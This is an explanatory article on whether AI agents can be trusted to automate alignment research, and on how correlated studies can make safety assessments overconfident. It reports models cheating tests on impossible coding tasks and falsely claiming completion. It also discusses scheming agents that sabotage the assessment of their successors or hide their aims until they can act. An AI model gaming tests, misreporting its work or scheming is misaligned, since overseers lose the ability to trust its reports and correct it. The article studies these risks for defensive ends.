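Each assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to assess the next agent. If they can't, the series of assessments can't continue, even if the new agent is well-meaning.

Small risks build up along the way. If each of ten new agents has a 2.4% chance of scheming despite a favourable assessment, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is scheming is

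1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁰ ≈ 22%

A scheming agent would then help to assess its successor, so one wrong assessment could spoil all the later ones.

The plan could fail because Agent 0 was scheming and sabotaged the research. The researchers could also fail to find any way to align the next agent, but then they would know not to release it. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and focus on developers who fail but believe they have succeeded.

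### How the argument works

For the plan to succeed, the assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated. Producing it involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers have to decide what a result on a proxy, such as an honesty benchmark, implies about how a model would behave when it could do serious harm. They also have to combine results whose uncertainties are related and choose which research to pursue. If people judge these matters badly, agents trained on their judgements will too, and reviewers with the same blind spots will approve the work.

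Some errors will be in individual studies, such as one that wrongly treats consistent answers as proof of honesty. Others will come from combining results, and can occur even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

In most fields, later work would expose both kinds of error. In alignment, the first sign of an error could be a disaster caused by a released model, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks well the first time. Rewarding agents for research that people approve of would not ensure this, because on these tasks approval is a poor sign of correctness.

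Current models do produce false results on hard problems. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on coding tasks impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But anyone who knows that a task is impossible can see that such a claim is false, so these figures are weak evidence about errors that reviewers would miss.

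### Why AI-made errors may be harder to spot

Human research contains hidden errors too, so the argument depends on reasons to expect worse from agents. One reason is that training on human feedback removes the errors that people notice. Suppose a collection of papers contains 100 errors and reviewers catch 80. Training that penalises those 80 might remove 75 of them and none of the other 20. Reviewers would then catch only 5 of the remaining 25.

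In this example, training has improved the research, but 20 errors still survive review. Training therefore makes matters worse only if it also teaches agents new errors that reviewers miss, or if reviewers check less carefully because the work looks cleaner. Bowkis and colleagues think training could teach agents such errors, since an agent rewarded for approval has a reason to produce whatever looks right.

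Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who had been warned could easily spot that name, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from much subtler clues, and such clues could reveal a test too.

The volume of research makes safety harder to judge, because reviewers will have to work quickly and an assessment may rest on thousands of related results. Copies of one model also share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes, as AI judges do. An argument for the safety of a superintelligence might even use concepts that people cannot follow at all. This concern is the most speculative of the three and applies mainly to later generations of AI, while the volume of research is already a problem.

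### Ten favourable studies

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave. If readers treat the papers as independent, they will be far too confident.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% chance that the model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each study comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming, so a favourable result divides the odds by three. After ten independent favourable studies, the odds are

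(0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.9)¹⁰ = 1/236,196

or about 1 chance in 236,000.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, in which case a scheming model passes every study as easily as a safe one. After n favourable studies, the odds are

(0.2/0.8) × (0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ + 0.1)

The term (1/3)ⁿ shrinks quickly, but the 0.1 stays. Ten favourable studies leave a 2.4% chance of scheming, almost 6,000 times the first answer.

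| Favourable studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 11 |
| 3 | 1 in 109 | 1 in 31 |
| 5 | 1 in 973 | 1 in 40 |
| 10 | 1 in 236,000 | 1 in 41 |
| 20 | 1 in 14 billion | 1 in 41 |

After the fifth study, more studies of the same kind hardly change the judgement of safety. They also would not reveal that the assumption is false. Ten favourable results raise the chance that it is false from 10% to about 12%, because such results are more likely if it is false.

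In alignment research, for example, most audits, benchmarks and tests on planted faults assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere.

Checking studies in pairs may not reveal that they depend on each other. Suppose two independent studies are each as likely to be wrong as right, and a third is wrong only when exactly one of them is. Any two of the three are independent, but all three are right a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. Dependence can also appear suddenly when models improve. Several studies might assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training. If that were true of one model but false of the next, all of those studies would fail together.

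Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured a similar effect in more than 20,000 calls to a language model. Agents read invented documents containing evidence about an unknown quantity and reported what they found. A program then combined their reports as if they were independent and calculated a likely range for the quantity. The range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with a single report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence, because each extra report narrowed the range while adding little information. When the reports drew on 16 separate sources of evidence, treating them as independent did no detectable harm.

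The wording of the reports was a poor guide to whether they shared a source. Bara tried a program that removes duplicates by grouping similar reports. The number of groups changed by 1.4 on average when the reports presented their evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of sources they drew on changed fourfold. Bara also proved that no method that uses only the reports can always tell repetition from independent confirmation. An assessment therefore needs a record of where each result came from, including the model, data and tools behind it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that three agents that share a model family or source may provide much less independent information than the number of messages suggests.

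Without such a record, the mistake is easy to miss. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of systems built from several agents, points out that when a calculation wrongly assumes independence, it still gives a reassuring number, and nothing in the process signals the error.

### The case for automating what people can check

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful and has a more modest goal. He wants AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and leaves the alignment of superintelligence to those systems.

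People can evaluate a piece of work by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. A reader who cannot follow a textbook on string theory can still check whether its authors are respected physicists and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most real evaluation combines the two. For example, a manager's checks may catch honest mistakes in an employee's code but miss bugs the employee deliberately hid. The checks are still useful if the manager has good reason to believe the employee hid none.

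For an AI system, examining the process means finding out how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. Suppose people can check answers to physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2, but not 3. Researchers could train a model on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. Success would be some evidence that a model trained on the problems people can check will also do well at difficulty 3. The method fails if the model deliberately behaves well only on the problems people can check, so Carlsmith gives priority to detecting and preventing scheming.

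Carlsmith then divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to raise a score. Ordinary science has no single score, but people can check its results with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue. The originality of an idea does not affect its category. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research under Carlsmith's definition because others could test its predictions.

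Much of alignment research is ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating that part first, then using the enormous amount of resulting research to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce those results. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, choose people who miss them unaided, and measure how many of the mistakes those people find with an AI system's help.

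The evidence since that essay appeared in 2025 supports the first half of the proposal better than the second. Agents have become good at raising scores on alignment benchmarks, but they failed at open-ended research in the shadow evaluations.

Bowkis and colleagues also regard generalisation from easier tasks and scalable oversight as the two leading approaches, but they doubt that researchers can confirm that generalisation has worked. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and developers instead train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty poorly, the agent will learn their faults. The physics example has a similar weakness, since the step from difficulty 2 to 3 may be unlike the step from 1 to 2.

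They think existing forms of scalable oversight also handle related evidence badly. Debate reduces a long argument to one step that a person can judge, but an assessment combines many probabilities that depend on each other. A debater could still challenge the claim that ten studies are independent, which would help. But the judge would then have to decide how likely the shared assumption is to be false, which is another fuzzy question.

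The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety argument is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first expert-level AI researcher without a major conceptual advance. That seems plausible for an agent only slightly more capable than today's. It is harder to believe for the tenth generation, when there will be much more evidence and earlier agents will have produced most of it.

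Cotton-Barratt adds direct alignment work, a category that neither of these accounts treats separately. This work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data or supervising it during training. It is engineering, unlike empirical research, which is science. Claude Sonnet 5's work on the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint is mostly of this kind. Direct work can make a model safer without providing much evidence that it is safe.

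In the most extreme form of direct work, an AI system that already wanted to be aligned would examine proposed changes to itself and accept those that made it more aligned. This could use all of the system's intelligence, but developers would first need a good safety assessment to be confident that the system was aligned enough to begin.

Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to be automated first, because it needs nearly the same skills as research on making models more capable. That makes it more urgent to work out what AI agents should measure. If agents can run thousands of experiments before anyone has improved the measures, developers will have many results with the same faults.

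### Human research and self-correction

Human research has the same faults, because people also share biases, follow fashions and build on each other's assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues accept this. They give reasons to expect more hidden errors from agents, but they don't measure the difference. To compare the two fairly, researchers could plant known errors in human and AI research and count how many reviewers find in each.

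Even if human alignment research is more reliable, it may be too slow to keep up with automated research on capabilities. If so, the realistic alternatives to automating alignment research are to do less alignment research or to slow AI development.

Science also corrects itself, as when physicists abandoned many wrong ideas because they could test them. But Bowkis and colleagues note that correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify, and that a field can also become less reliable over time.

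*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why alignment may be even worse off. The most informative test of an idea is often the most dangerous. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while an experiment in a dish is safe but less informative. Developers of an AI system that trades shares can test it with virtual money and then with real money, getting more direct feedback at each step at a risk they may accept. But nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training.

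The answer depends partly on how suddenly models change. In the discussion of Griffin's note, one participant pointed out that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with frequent releases and small gaps between models. If that continues, many faults will show up while they are still fairly harmless. Alignment does get some feedback of this kind. In 2026, incidents in cybersecurity evaluations led Anthropic to raise its estimate of risk. But a model that hides its aims until it can achieve them would give no such warning, even if its abilities grew gradually.

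A different objection came from the online discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, where one participant expected readers to know that AI-generated research is unreliable and to discount it. A million papers by AI agents might then move opinion only as much as a few thousand by people. Wasted effort would be a bigger problem than false confidence.

People will probably discount such work, which would help with errors in single results but much less with assumptions the results share. If the developer in the example counts each favourable study as half a study, ten of them still lower its estimate of the chance of scheming to about 1 in 970, when the right answer is 1 in 41. Enough papers will outweigh any fixed discount per paper, so the discount has to apply to the whole group.

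Other participants compared the problem to finance. Before 2008, analysts priced bundles of mortgages using correlations estimated from years in which house prices had only risen. Each model fitted its data, but the combined position failed when prices fell. One participant doubted that better methods of combining the evidence would have caught the problem, because nobody involved had a reason to question their shared assumption.

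An engineer who verifies physical systems thought the paper overstated how much of the problem is impossible to supervise. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep searching for kinds they missed. This turns part of a vague judgement into a measurement. The engineer agreed that this method would not solve the problem of related evidence, and that it works poorly when measuring a system changes how it behaves.

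### Safety cases and outside review

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a critic can see which claims the conclusion depends on. Engineers have long used safety cases for dangerous equipment, and AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report presented its case as numbered claims. One concerned what to expect before any tests, given experience with earlier models,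 the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. Another concerned the alignment assessment.

This structure has helped outsiders find weak points. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR reviewed a different argument, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low, and found that the argument did not adequately support that conclusion. The reviewers objected to the reasoning as a whole and to how Anthropic had interpreted evidence about the model's use. More experiments would not have fixed these faults, because they lay in how Anthropic combined and interpreted the results.

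Outside review is not yet routine. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the trust overseeing Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not, and he recommends that it request one next time.

A safety case also applies only to the system it describes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns against carrying a certificate over to a new version of a model. In the plan with successive agents, every generation would need its own case, and the developer would have to check whether each old assumption still held.

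### Modelling the shared assumptions

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain claims, with arrows showing which claims affect which others and a probability for each relationship. The calculation with ten studies is a small example. One claim is that the model is scheming, another is that the shared assumption is true, and arrows run from both to every result. Bowkis and colleagues cite a proposal to use such networks in safety cases, and they suggest testing how well agents combine related evidence on problems where the right answer is known. They say both ideas might help but don't claim that either has already worked in alignment.

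A network shows which further research is worth doing. In the example, ten more studies of the same kind would barely reduce the chance of scheming. But if five of the original ten had relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance would have been about 0.27% instead of 2.4%.

Testing the assumption itself also helps. Suppose a test comes out favourable 95% of the time if the assumption is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One favourable result lowers the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 2.3%, and the chance of scheming after the ten studies falls to about 0.6%. Further studies that relied on the assumption could not lower the chance of scheming that far, however many were run.

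But somebody has to estimate the probabilities that go into the network. After many favourable studies, the odds of scheming are roughly the original odds multiplied by the chance that the shared assumption is false. An expert who put that chance at 1% would get a final risk of 0.25% from the same studies, a tenth of the earlier figure. The network usefully makes this guess visible, but the final risk depends more on the guess than on the experiments. The network also leaves out any assumption that nobody has noticed.

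A written list of assumptions would be a simpler start. One participant in the discussion of the paper had built a tool that shows which projects rely on the same dataset or assumption, and so would all be in doubt if it were faulty, but had not yet found the tool useful enough to replace ordinary ways of working. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a similar register of uncertainties that researchers update as evidence arrives. An audit of eight alignment papers found almost nothing of this kind.

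A research programme can also spread its work across different assumptions from the start. Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the paper's four authors, helped found Resolution, a non-profit. *Sequent*, by Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, announced the organisation under its earlier name in June 2026. Resolution pursues several theoretical and experimental approaches, any of which might fail, hoping that at least one will give good reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. It is investing heavily in automation and expects theory to help it select promising directions, so these critics of automated alignment research are trying to make it more reliable rather than avoid it.

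### Replication by people who expect a mistake

Navaie would require at least one hostile replication of every major safety claim, by an independent team that assumes the claim is wrong and tries to refute it. Such replications are still rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is small and Navaie alone classified the papers, but the upper end of the 95% range for the share of papers citing any of these checks is only 28%.

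METR's reviews partly provide this remedy. A reviewer who examines a company's reasoning can find a bad inference, but would have to repeat the experiments to discover that the data were wrong.

The second team should also work separately. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, compares people who review an AI system's analysis with people who do their own before seeing it. Suppose the system finds 65% of the hazards in a design, and an engineer working alone finds 85%. If the engineer reads the system's analysis first, it may narrow what the engineer looks for. An engineer who then finds only a fifth of the hazards the system missed brings the total to

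0.65 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 72%

which is worse than the engineer working alone. If the two work separately and miss hazards independently, together they find

1 − 0.35 × 0.15 ≈ 95%

The engineer's loss of attention in this example is an assumption. Separate work also helps less if both parties have the same blind spots, so agents built on the same model as the original researchers would be a poor choice for the replication, even if they never saw the original work.

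### Testing judgement and condensing the evidence

Bowkis and colleagues suggest checking agents' judgement against finished research. The shadow evaluations came close to this, but they tested whether agents could produce good research, not whether they could weigh a body of evidence correctly.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team searches for them with AI help. The contest would show which errors escape which kinds of review, although the hidden errors may not resemble accidental ones, as with faults planted in models.

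Their most unusual proposal is to reduce the amount of evidence people have to review. An agent would regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies meant to capture what the field had learned. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the new studies would score. People could then check a few studies carefully instead of skimming thousands, and would have fewer dependencies between results to untangle. Asking an agent to pick the most important existing papers would also reduce the reading, but people would have to trust its choice.

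The proposal is still untested, and its scoring rule has a serious weakness. It rewards a summary for predicting what the original papers concluded, whether or not they were right. If all the papers rely on the same false assumption, a summary that repeats their mistake will score better than one that corrects it.
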